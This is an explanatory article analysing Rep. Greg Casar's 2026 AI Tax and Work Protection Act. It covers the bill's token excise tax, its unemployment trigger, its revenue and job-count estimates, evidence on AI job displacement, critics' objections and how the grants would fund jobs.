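# How Rep. Casar's 2026 AI tax bill would pay for jobs, and how that compares with basic income and retraining

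## The bill and the job losses it is meant to answer

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), a US House bill, would tax companies that sell artificial intelligence and spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care, elder care and other public services. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and former labour organiser who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 6 August 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. Some people call it a September bill because it reached a wider public through a Fortune article of 1 September, Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026).

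The case for the bill rests mostly on a forecast by some heads of AI companies that their products will put large numbers of people out of work. Casar wants a tax and a jobs programme in place before that happens. It has not happened yet, and US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

### The tax, the agency and the unemployment trigger

The AI tax is an excise tax, a tax on one kind of good or activity, like those on petrol and cigarettes, rather than on profit. It would apply to tokens, the small units of data in which AI models process text and other material. A common word may be one token and a rare one several. Businesses usually pay for AI by the token, so OnLabor, a blog on labour law, likens a token's price to a wage for machine labour. Each company would pay either a percentage of the market value of its tokens, starting at 2 percent, or a percentage of its AI sales, starting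 at 3 percent, whichever is higher. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to run, so there may be no sale to tax. Rep. Greg Casar's office explained in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that in that case the company deploying the model would pay, provided it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

The money would go into a trust fund, a federal account reserved for this purpose, and a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor would award grants from it. States, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions could receive grants and would do the hiring. The bill would therefore create a public employment programme, in which government pays, directly or through grants, for jobs meant for people who would otherwise lack work. Unlike a job guarantee, which legally promises a public job to anyone who wants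 one, the bill would not entitle someone who lost a job to AI to a new one, though their chances of finding work would improve if a grant recipient nearby were hiring.

The tax rates would rise with unemployment. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, gives the measure as U-4, an official rate slightly wider than the one in the headlines. The headline rate leaves out people who have not looked for work in the past four weeks, apart from those on temporary layoff. U-4 adds back what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls discouraged workers: people who want a job, are available for one and have looked in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is none for them. They go into both halves of the fraction:

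U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labour force + discouraged workers)

At a U-4 of 5.0 percent or less the starting rates would hold, and above that a formula would raise them.

U-4 is a sensible choice over the headline rate, which falls when people give up looking for work. But it still misses graduates who go back to university because nobody is hiring, 60-year-olds who retire early, and anyone who has moved to a worse-paid job or fewer hours. The sponsors seem to know this, since the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on pay, hours and temporary work as well as on job loss. However, the findings would not change the tax rate. U-4 also does not distinguish between causes of unemployment, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax just as a wave of automation would.

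Discussions of the bill often include two other responses to job loss, universal basic income and retraining. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of need or whether they work. Retraining teaches workers the skills for a different job, usually after a layoff or before an expected one. Casar prefers jobs to basic income, and his bill lets up to a fifth of the trust fund's money go to training each year.

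### From an article in May to a bill in August

Casar first set out the plan in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, published on 28 May 2026 in The American Prospect, a progressive magazine. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so a company that replaces a worker with AI gets what Casar calls "functionally a tax break". An AI tax would shrink that advantage. Its revenue would also grow with AI use, and it would bring in money even if the layoffs came before the AI companies made a profit.

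The payroll-tax argument is correct, but the sums are small. An employer owes 7.65 percent in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000. If the employer spent the same $60,000 on AI, and the seller passed on a 3 percent tax in full, the tax would add $1,800, about two fifths of the payroll tax. If the AI did the same work for $10,000, the tax would add $300 to a purchase that saved the employer $50,000, which seems unlikely to change the employer's decision. The case for the bill therefore rests more on the money it would raise for jobs than on discouraging employers from replacing workers with AI.

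Casar anticipated two objections in the article. The first was that a tax would slow companies' adoption of AI. He called this "a feature as much as a bug", because slower layoffs give workers time to adapt. The second was that the tax would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. He replied that he had no interest in a race to the bottom. That reply reflects his priorities but leaves open whether customers would move to foreign models, which would affect the tax revenue as well as the companies.

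The plan changed on its way into the bill:

- The article proposed measuring computing power as well as tokens, so that companies could not escape the tax by changing how they count tokens. The bill drops computing power, taxes the tokens' market value and uses the company's AI sales as the second yardstick.
- The article wanted a higher rate for AI that big corporations use than for AI that individuals use. The bill has no such split, though its rule for open-weight models does single out companies that use them to save on labour.
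- In the article the tax rate was to move as needed to keep AI from raising unemployment at all. Casar's model was the Universal Service Fund, a charge on telephone companies that regulators reset every quarter to cover the cost of subsidised service. The bill ties the rate to U-4 by formula instead.

The last change matters most because a formula does not ensure that the revenue will match the number of people out of work, whereas a charge that regulators reset to meet a target can be adjusted as the problem grows.

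In June, between the article and the bill, Foushee and Casar introduced a smaller measure, the AI Workforce Impact Study Act. It would direct the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to estimate how many jobs AI has destroyed and created since 2022. Proposing a remedy six weeks after proposing to measure the problem is slightly awkward, but the two bills are compatible, and the study would help whoever ran the programme.

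The larger bill had union support from the start. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, joined the sponsors on the press call announcing it, as did Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama. The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees also supports the bill, as do two progressive advocacy groups, Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action. The unions could also benefit from the bill, since their members work in schools and public services that could receive the grants, and unions could apply for grants themselves.

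Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued for the bill in the statement from Rep. Greg Casar's office. She said that if Silicon Valley is right about AI replacing millions of jobs, the country needs a plan, and if it is wrong, the tax "will raise little revenue". But the tax could raise plenty with hardly anyone out of work if AI companies sold a great deal to customers who use AI alongside their staff. The starting rates apply however low unemployment is. The bill should therefore be judged as a permanent programme that expands in bad times, rather than as an insurance policy that pays out only in a disaster.

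### The bill's prospects in Congress

The House referred the bill to its Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, which handles taxes. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, became a cosponsor on 20 August. No Republican has cosponsored the bill, and the House has not voted on it.

The bill has little time left, because it lapses if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and gather cosponsors again, which he can do whichever party holds the House. The November 2026 elections affect whether it gets a hearing, because the majority party chooses the committee chairs who decide that. In May the progressive news site Common Dreams called action of this kind a longshot with Donald Trump in office and Republicans in control of the federal government. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and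 overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so even if the House passed the bill, it could not become law unless Trump accepted it or many Republicans voted for it.

A reintroduced bill would also face competing proposals from within Casar's own party. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a new excise tax and changes to how data centres are taxed. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public shares in them. Fortune has published an estimate that the Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days would add $4.1 trillion to the national debt. A bill that raises its own money might look attractive by comparison, but it would have to compete with the party's other plans for floor time.

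Republicans have so far sponsored more modest measures. Senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted joined two Democrats on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve the tracking of AI layoffs and provide for a study of rapid retraining. In the House, Mike Lawler backs a tax credit for companies that train their staff in AI.

The industry's position is unclear. Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates friendly to AI companies, started 2026 with $70 million, according to figures that Common Dreams took from an advocacy project critical of the fund. Yet Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on the revenue from using AI models, the same rate at which Casar's tax on AI sales would start. When Osmonbekov asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they supported the proposed taxes, neither responded.

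### What has been measured so far

The national figures show no sign of mass job loss. Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell by a tenth of a percentage point. Rainey attributes the fall to people leaving the labour market, which has shrunk by a million over the year on the official count. If AI were driving people to give up looking for work, the figures would look roughly like this. But Berger, in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), doubts that the labour force is really shrinking yet, and notes that the share of people of prime working age with a job held steady at 80.7 percent. U-4, an unemployment measure that would include at least some of those giving up, fell from 4.6 percent in May to 4.4 percent in September,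 according to FRED's *Total Unemployed Plus Discouraged Workers* (2026). It therefore looks unlikely that AI has put large numbers of people out of work who are missing from the unemployment count.

The number of layoffs that employers blame on AI gives a similar picture. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office reported in *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026) that AI was cited as a factor in 54,694 job losses in 2025, just under 5 percent of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced that year. This count is unreliable because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it is the real cause. It also leaves out people whom companies never hired.

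The best evidence of an effect concerns those people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. The study's main result is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and layoffs contribute little. It appears in occupations where people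 use AI more to do tasks for them than to help with them.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample rose about 6 percent over the period, and it rose about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

It remains uncertain how much of the 19 percent gap AI caused, as the researchers acknowledge. The gap shrinks once they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that estimates controlling for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they are set up. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology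 firms. Neither high interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt 23-year-olds in automatable jobs while sparing 45-year-olds in the same jobs. AI seems to me the most likely single explanation for part of the gap, though the size of that part is unknown.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

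### What people forecast

The forecasts are much larger. Amodei told the news site Axios in May 2025 that AI could push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In a labour force of about 170 million, that means roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work than today. Casar's article describes the prediction as "Great Depression levels", which fits the upper end better than the lower, since unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 but also reached 10 percent in 2009.

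Amodei's range is one executive's judgement, not an estimate derived from employment data. He knows better than most what the next models can do, but not necessarily how fast employers will reorganise around them or what new work will appear. The earliest date in his forecast, May 2026, passed with unemployment near 4 percent, but the forecast runs until 2030. Employers also expect AI to reduce employment, but by much less than he does. In early 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed some 7,000 firms. Genre and Parpais found that these firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

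Current data cannot settle the question, because AI is improving quickly and job losses that start slowly could still become severe. Casar says he hopes the optimists are right, but would still rather have a system ready even if the crisis never comes. For now, the AI tax would stay at its starting rates. It would go above them only if U-4 rose more than 0.6 points from its September level, which is about a million more people out of work or too discouraged to look.

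## How much money there would be for jobs

At current AI sales, the AI tax would raise roughly $4 billion a year, enough for about 42,000 jobs. One percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people. For the tax to pay for jobs for all of them at the starting rates, AI sales would have to be about forty times what they are now.

### How a company would work out its tax

While U-4 is at or below 5 percent, a company would owe 2 percent of the market value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is larger. Certain dealings with affiliated companies would count as sales, because a company could otherwise supply AI to its own subsidiary for almost nothing and owe almost no tax on it. Casar told DealBook, a New York Times newsletter, that the sales measure would stop companies gaming the definition of a token, according to an interview excerpt in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*.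 Taxing the tokens' value already guards against that, since a token twice as big would be worth twice as much. The sales measure is more useful against a company that undervalues its tokens.

The 2 percent token calculation gives a larger sum than the 3 percent sales calculation only if a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its sales. If the company sold every token at the market price, token value and sales would be equal, and it would always pay on sales. But AI companies also sell flat-rate subscriptions and let people use their models for free, so their tokens can be worth more than their sales. For example, if a company has $10 billion in sales, half from businesses that pay the market price and half from subscribers who use tokens worth twice what they pay, its tokens are worth $5 billion plus $10 billion, or $15 billion. Both calculations then give $300 million, and any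 free use would make the token calculation larger.

It is unclear how much free use would be taxed. PRIA describes a tax on tokens "processed", which would seem to include free chats and a company's own use of its models, while Rep. Greg Casar's office refers to tokens companies "sell". The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and if free use counted, it would have to decide what a free token is worth.

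Both rates rise when U-4 exceeds 5 percent. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law, so even if Congress passed it in 2027, the money would not start to arrive until 2028.

### What the tax would raise now

Casar's office gave no revenue estimate when it announced the bill. Congress's estimators usually assess a bill only after a committee has approved it, and no committee has approved this one. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, expects a smaller rival proposal to raise $1.76 billion a year by taxing the electricity used by large data centres at one cent per kilowatt-hour.

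Casar's tax can be roughly estimated from the revenue of the two biggest AI sellers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters at these levels would bring the two companies a total of about $107 billion.

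The latest figures are higher. Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent sales pace multiplied out to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Three percent of the combined $131 billion is about $3.9 billion.

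This estimate could be much too high or much too low. It leaves out the AI sales of Google, Microsoft, Meta and everyone else, but it includes sales outside the United States, which the tax might not reach. Reports on OpenAI's revenue also disagree. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, $20 billion above the later figure for the same month. That difference alone would change the tax by $600 million. If the two companies' tokens were worth twice their sales, they would owe $5.2 billion instead of $3.9 billion. Still, the tax would have to raise many times more than any of these amounts to pay for jobs on the scale Casar has in mind.

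### How many jobs that would buy

The other number needed is the cost per job-year, which is total spending divided by the number of jobs it supports for one year. A round figure of $75,000 would cover a wage of about $50,000 plus payroll tax, health insurance, supervision and some materials. Some care jobs would cost less, and construction jobs could easily cost more if the grant also pays for materials and machinery.

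With taxable sales of $100 billion, the sum goes as follows:

1. A 3 percent tax raises $3 billion.
2. If the full fifth that the bill allows for training goes to training, $2.4 billion remains.
3. At $75,000 each, that pays for 32,000 jobs for a year.

The table repeats this for other levels of sales and other costs. It excludes the Work Protection Administration's running costs, which would also come out of the trust fund.

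| Taxable AI sales | Tax at 3 percent | Left for jobs | Jobs at $50,000 | Jobs at $75,000 | Jobs at $100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | 48,000 | 32,000 | 24,000 |
| $131 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic now) | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion | 63,000 | 42,000 | 31,000 |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion | 240,000 | 160,000 | 120,000 |
| $1 trillion | $30 billion | $24 billion | 480,000 | 320,000 | 240,000 |

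Employing 1.7 million people, equal to one percentage point of unemployment, would cost $127.5 billion a year at $75,000 per job. If a fifth of the trust fund still went to training, the tax would have to raise $159 billion. A 3 percent tax would raise that much only if AI sales reached $5.3 trillion, about a sixth of US GDP. At current sales, the rate would have to be 122 percent, so customers would pay more in tax than for the AI itself. Even at $50,000 per job, the rate would have to be 81 percent. If sales reached $1 trillion, a 16 percent rate would cover the $75,000 jobs.

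If AI sales doubled every year, they could reach $1 trillion in about three years and $5.3 trillion in a little over five. Anthropic is counting on growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current sales. But OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and Anthropic has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

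Growth would not solve the whole problem, because job losses could grow too. Suppose an employer stops paying $75,000 for a worker and pays $75,000 for AI instead. The tax on that purchase is $2,250, and at most a fifth of it goes to training, which leaves $1,800 for jobs. It would therefore take about 42 such replacements to pay for one new job, and more in practice, since employers mostly replace workers with AI when the AI is cheaper. The tax can pay for a job for every displaced worker only if most of its revenue comes from AI that displaces nobody, such as AI used by students or by employees alongside their usual work. In the example of 1.7 million people, this would require about $3.1 million of AI sales per person.

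However, not everyone who loses a job needs a publicly funded one. US employers made roughly 63 million hires in 2025, according to a Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026), and many displaced workers would find new jobs this way. If one in ten of the 1.7 million needed a grant-funded job, the tax would have to raise about $16 billion. That would require either $530 billion in sales at the starting rate, about four times today's sales, or a 12 percent rate on today's sales. The AI tax could plausibly pay for a programme of that size, but it would fall far short of funding Casar's stated goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them.

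### Whether revenue would grow with need

Casar told DealBook that the tax falls on something that "would grow as unemployment grows". He is right if employers lay people off because they are buying more AI. AI sales would go up, the U-4 unemployment rate would pass 5 percent, the tax rates would rise, and the trust fund would receive a larger share of those sales.

If AI caused only moderate unemployment, though, the tax rates might not rise. Goldman Sachs researchers expect unemployment to increase by half a percentage point while displaced workers look for new jobs, though they think a period of higher unemployment is possible, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Adding that to September's U-4 of 4.4 percent gives 4.9 percent. About 850,000 more people would be out of work, but the tax would still be at its starting rates and, at current sales, would pay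 for jobs for one in twenty of them.

U-4 doesn't count lower pay or shorter hours, so those wouldn't raise the tax rates either. The trust fund would still take in more money as AI sales rose, but only at the starting rates.

An ordinary recession could raise the rates, and extra money for jobs would be welcome then, since a laid-off builder needs work as much as a laid-off translator does. But higher rates might not bring in more money. Companies short of cash might cut their spending on AI, or they might buy more of it to save on wages. The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so nobody knows which effect would be larger. If AI sales fell by a fifth, the sales rate would have to rise from 3 to 3.75 percent to keep revenue the same. The Treasury could also suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, according to PRIA. If it treated a deep recession as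 one, the trust fund could lose income when the most people were looking for work.

Tax revenue would also depend on the price of AI, because the bill taxes what customers spend, or what the tokens are worth. If prices halve and use doubles, tax revenue stays the same even though AI is doing twice as much work. Falling prices have not hurt AI companies' revenue so far. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in a quarter despite what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts". But this may not last once most employers have adopted AI, and very cheap AI could replace many workers while generating little tax.

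The rates would also fall again as unemployment fell, even though the Work Protection Administration would give priority to grants for permanent, full-time jobs. For illustration, if the sales rate doubled to 6 percent in a slump and then returned to 3 percent, the trust fund would support 84,000 jobs during the slump and 42,000 afterwards, assuming current sales. Cities and charities that had hired permanent staff would then have to replace half the funding or let people go. Growth in AI sales could make up the difference, but a city would struggle to promise permanent jobs based on a sales forecast.

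A reserve would help with the timing. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes putting the revenue in a lockbox until displaced workers need it. At current sales, though, five years of Casar's tax would save just under $20 billion, which would pay for jobs for one percentage point of unemployment for less than two months. Osmonbekov reports that DuckDuckGo is willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its own AI use. A 10 percent tax on all current sales would save $65 billion over the same five years, enough to pay for those jobs for about six months. Money in the lockbox would not pay for any jobs until it was released.

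### The telephone charge Casar took as his model

The regulators of the Universal Service Fund, which Casar suggested copying, work backwards from the money they need. They estimate the fund's costs for the next quarter, divide by the revenue they expect telephone companies to earn, and charge the companies that percentage. Applied to the AI tax, the rule would be:

tax rate = (jobs needed × cost per job-year + training costs) ÷ taxable AI sales

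This would deal with some of the problems above. The regulators could count people already in grant-funded jobs as part of the need, so the money for permanent posts would not disappear in a recovery. They could also respond to falling pay or weak hiring of young people without waiting for U-4 to reach 5 percent. If AI sales doubled while the need stayed the same, they could halve the rate. The Supreme Court upheld the telephone charge in 2025, so Congress could probably give an AI tax a similar design.

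However, the rule cannot raise enough money from a small industry to fund a large programme. To employ the 850,000 people in the Goldman Sachs estimate at $75,000 each, regulators would have to charge 61 percent of current AI sales. If only a tenth of those people needed the jobs, the rate would be 6 percent, which is at least conceivable.

The telephone charge has climbed from under 10 percent in the early 2000s to more than 30 percent, largely because the telephone revenue it applies to has fallen while the fund's costs have not. The rate of an AI tax with the same rule could also climb in a recession, because regulators would need more money from lower sales. The higher rate would then give customers a reason to buy even less. A target rule would probably need a maximum rate, and once the tax reached it, the rest of the money would have to come from another source.

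### Objections to the tax and the replies

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue that a tax high enough to slow AI down would shrink the sales it depends on, and that a tax that raises substantial revenue can do little to slow AI down. Casar wants both effects. The conflict hardly matters at 3 percent, because few customers would give up AI over such a small price rise, but it would matter a lot at the rates needed to fund mass employment. Suppose the tax doubled the price of AI and customers kept spending $131 billion, tax included. They would get half as much AI, and the tax would raise about $65 billion, well short of the $159 billion needed to fund jobs for one percentage point of unemployment.

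Gordon and Patel also point out that the cost of a token tax would spread through the economy, because businesses use AI to produce other things. A hospital that used AI to write up patient notes could end up paying more for it even if it had not laid anyone off. Casar says providers should pay the tax, not consumers, but a law can only decide who sends the money to the Treasury. Sellers will pass on as much of the cost as their competitors let them. OpenAI has no profits to absorb the tax. Its adjusted losses widened even as its quarterly revenue reached $10 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

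Many economists would rather tax profits. When DealBook put this to Casar, he answered that corporate profits "could be related or unrelated to the A.I. itself". This does not answer the complaint that his tax on sales is inefficient, but it would collect money now from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while a tax on their profits might collect very little for years. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that the three companies are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic has since told investors that it made a profit in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, a measure that typically leaves out some costs.

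The Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours broad taxes with low rates, objects to any special tax on AI. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that countries which adopt technology slowly fall behind, and compares an AI tax to a tax meant to slow down railways in the nineteenth century. He also denies that the tax code favours automation, because firms can deduct wages in full from taxable income but have often had to spread equipment deductions over several years. That is a fair point about income tax, but Casar's complaint is about payroll tax. The historical comparison also seems weak at the bill's starting rates. Muresianu cites the harm done by tariffs on capital goods in the 1890s, but tariffs in that period were commonly many times higher than 3 percent.

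His argument that Congress should not design taxes around an extreme outcome that may never happen is stronger. Serena Booth replies that the tax would raise little money if that outcome never happened. She is right for now, since $3.9 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of annual federal spending. She would be wrong if AI sales kept growing, though an industry with a trillion dollars in sales could probably afford a 3 percent tax.

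Both sets of critics would tax a wider base. Gordon and Patel prefer heavier taxes on income from capital, and Muresianu would introduce a value-added tax, a tax on consumption that every other developed country has. The size of the base is a strong argument for their proposals, because the $159 billion is more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined current sales but only about 0.5 percent of US GDP.

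Closing existing tax breaks could raise far more than the AI tax. Ramzanali, who supports Casar's bill, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, enough to pay for a million jobs at $75,000 each. Congress could not recover all of it every year, because some of these breaks only delay a company's tax. The jobs would also have to compete for the money with other programmes and the federal debt, which Gordon and Patel expect to keep rising even if AI speeds up growth.

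An AI tax might be easier to pass than these alternatives. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Gordon and Patel worry that a narrow tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had solved the problem of the national debt, and the same danger applies to jobs. Voters who hear that AI companies are paying for new jobs may assume there will be enough of them, but at current sales the tax would fund about one job for every forty people that one percentage point of unemployment represents.

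## How a grant would become a job

The AI tax would pay for about 42,000 jobs at current AI sales. Cities, charities, unions and other organisations would compete for federal grants and hire the workers themselves. The jobs would have good benefits, but the process would be slow, and grant recipients could apparently hire people who had never lost work to AI.

PRIA's summary is the fullest account of the grant rules, but the bill itself may contain rules that the summary leaves out.

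### From the trust fund to a pay packet

An imaginary city of 150,000 people wants a crew of 12 to fix roofs, wiring and damp in the homes of its poorer residents. The Work Protection Administration would start by inviting applications, probably much as the Labor Department does now. The department's *Workforce Opportunity for Rural Communities (WORC) Round 6* (2024), a grant competition for Appalachia, the Mississippi Delta and the northern border region, required applicants to submit everything through a federal website by 20 June 2024.

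Reviewers would then score the city's proposal. An earlier notice for the same programme, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Workforce Opportunity for Rural Communities (WORC)*, lists five criteria: the need for the project, the project itself, its expected results and whether they would last, the applicant's ability to manage money and staff, and the budget. A risk review follows the scoring. The city would therefore have to show both that its residents had leaking roofs and that its finance office could handle a federal grant. A small town with worse roofs but no grant writer would be at a disadvantage.

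If the city won the grant, it would draw down the money as it paid its bills. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's terms for existing awards, the recipient also files the financial and performance reports and is responsible for any organisation it passes money to. If the city paid a local charity to run the crew and the charity lost its timesheets, the city would be responsible.

At $75,000 per job, the crew would cost $900,000 a year. The table shows where the money might go if training gets the full fifth of the trust fund allowed for it. The wage and health figures are illustrative, and the table leaves out the Work Protection Administration's own costs.

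| Use | Cost per job | Share of each dollar of AI tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training programmes | none | 20 cents |
| Wages | $50,000 | 53 cents |
| Employer's payroll tax | $3,825 | 4 cents |
| Employer's share of health insurance | $12,000 | 13 cents |
| Supervision, tools, materials and cover for leave | $9,175 | 10 cents |

So about half of each tax dollar would go to workers as pre-tax wages. The amount in the last row looks small for a crew that needs a van and roofing materials, so the city would probably have to ask for more than $75,000 per job or pay for the materials itself.

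The agency's director would have to report on grants and jobs within a year of the first award and every year after that. The 12 workers would be easy to count because they would be on a payroll, but it would be much harder to find out whether they would have had jobs without the grant.

### What each job would have to offer

According to PRIA, the bill sets five conditions on the jobs and gives priority to one kind of post:

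- **At least 30 hours a week.** A recipient could not split one job into two part-time ones to double its job count. Thirty hours is also the point at which the Affordable Care Act treats an employee as full-time.
- **Pay at or above the applicable minimum wage.** This stops recipients from using the programme as a source of labour cheaper than the law otherwise allows.
- **Health cover comparable to that of federal employees.** Many Americans lose their insurance along with their job, so this could matter as much as the wage to someone with a sick child. The government pays up to 75 percent of the premium for its own staff.
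- **At least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.** Federal law already gives many workers 12 weeks, but unpaid. If one member of the repair crew took the full leave on full pay, the city would spend about $11,500 on wages for that time and might also need a replacement.
- **Main duties done by a human being.** Otherwise a recipient could win a grant to staff a helpline and spend it on a chatbot.
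- **Priority for permanent, full-time jobs.** This is meant to discourage short make-work projects, but it is a preference, so temporary posts could still win grants.

The pay condition is weak. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and Texas, Casar's home state, doesn't set a higher one. A 30-hour-a-week job there could pay as little as $11,310 a year, less than the health insurance might cost the employer. Few people would take a roofing job at that wage, so the city would have to offer more. A grant recipient hiring care assistants in a poor county might not have to.

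The bill may protect pay in other ways. Its official record cites the sections of federal law on the right to organise, so the bill probably gives workers some union protection, though PRIA does not describe it. The record does not cite the Davis-Bacon Act, which requires locally prevailing wages on federal construction contracts. Congress often extends that requirement to grants.

The rule about human duties would be easy to apply to a roofer but hard to apply to a reporter who edits AI-drafted articles. The Work Protection Administration would have to decide what counts as a main duty. Under a strict definition, grant-funded workers might have to do by hand what others in their occupation do with software, which would prepare them poorly for their next job.

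Making the jobs permanent is difficult for a different reason: the city would need $900,000 a year from somewhere else to keep the crew after the grant ends. A sensible reviewer would ask where that money would come from, but the cities with convincing answers would often be those that could have afforded a repair crew without the grant.

### The 17 fields

Grants could pay for work in 17 fields. PRIA and Leddy between them name nine:

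- child care
- elder care
- education
- health care
- housing
- infrastructure, including its maintenance
- conservation
- scientific research
- local news

Neither names the rest, although the bill may count building infrastructure and maintaining it as separate fields.

The broad list of fields helps because the jobs AI can do most easily are mostly office jobs. A laid-off copywriter could plausibly move to a local newspaper or a school but might not be safe working on a roof. But the money would be spread thinly. If the Work Protection Administration divided 42,000 jobs equally, each field would get about 2,500.

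Neither PRIA nor Leddy mentions any division of the money among fields or regions. The agency could therefore put most of it into housing, or into a few states with good grant writers, unless the bill's text prevents it. An equal split among the 435 House districts would give each about 97 jobs, and the repair crew would account for 12 of its district's jobs. Members of Congress would like an equal split, but AI layoffs are unlikely to be spread equally. A formula based on local unemployment would send more of the money to places that had lost jobs.

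### Who would get the jobs

Rep. Greg Casar's office says the programme would create jobs "to offset AI layoffs", but neither the office nor PRIA mentions a rule reserving those jobs for people who lost work to AI. PRIA specifies only that recipients must hire adults. The imaginary city could advertise for 12 repair workers and choose the best applicants, who might well be roofers who already have jobs. Some unemployed people might then fill the roofers' old jobs, but a laid-off bookkeeper probably would not.

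Reserving the jobs would be difficult. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, an analysis of other bills by the research organisation GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Better records would help, and Osmonbekov reports that Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, has also co-introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies disclose AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. But those disclosures would miss anyone laid off by a small firm. A rule that required proof of a layoff would also exclude young people whom employers never hired, and they perhaps have the best claim to the jobs.

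A simpler approach would be to favour people who have been out of work for a long time, whatever the cause. The Labor Department already runs a programme of subsidised part-time jobs for older people on low incomes. The U.S. Code's *Competitive requirements relating to grant awards* requires the Secretary of Labor to choose that programme's grant recipients partly by how many eligible people they can serve, with particular consideration for those in greatest economic and social need. The Work Protection Administration could similarly give grant applicants extra points for hiring people who had been looking for work for six months. Its annual reports could then show what each new worker did before being hired.

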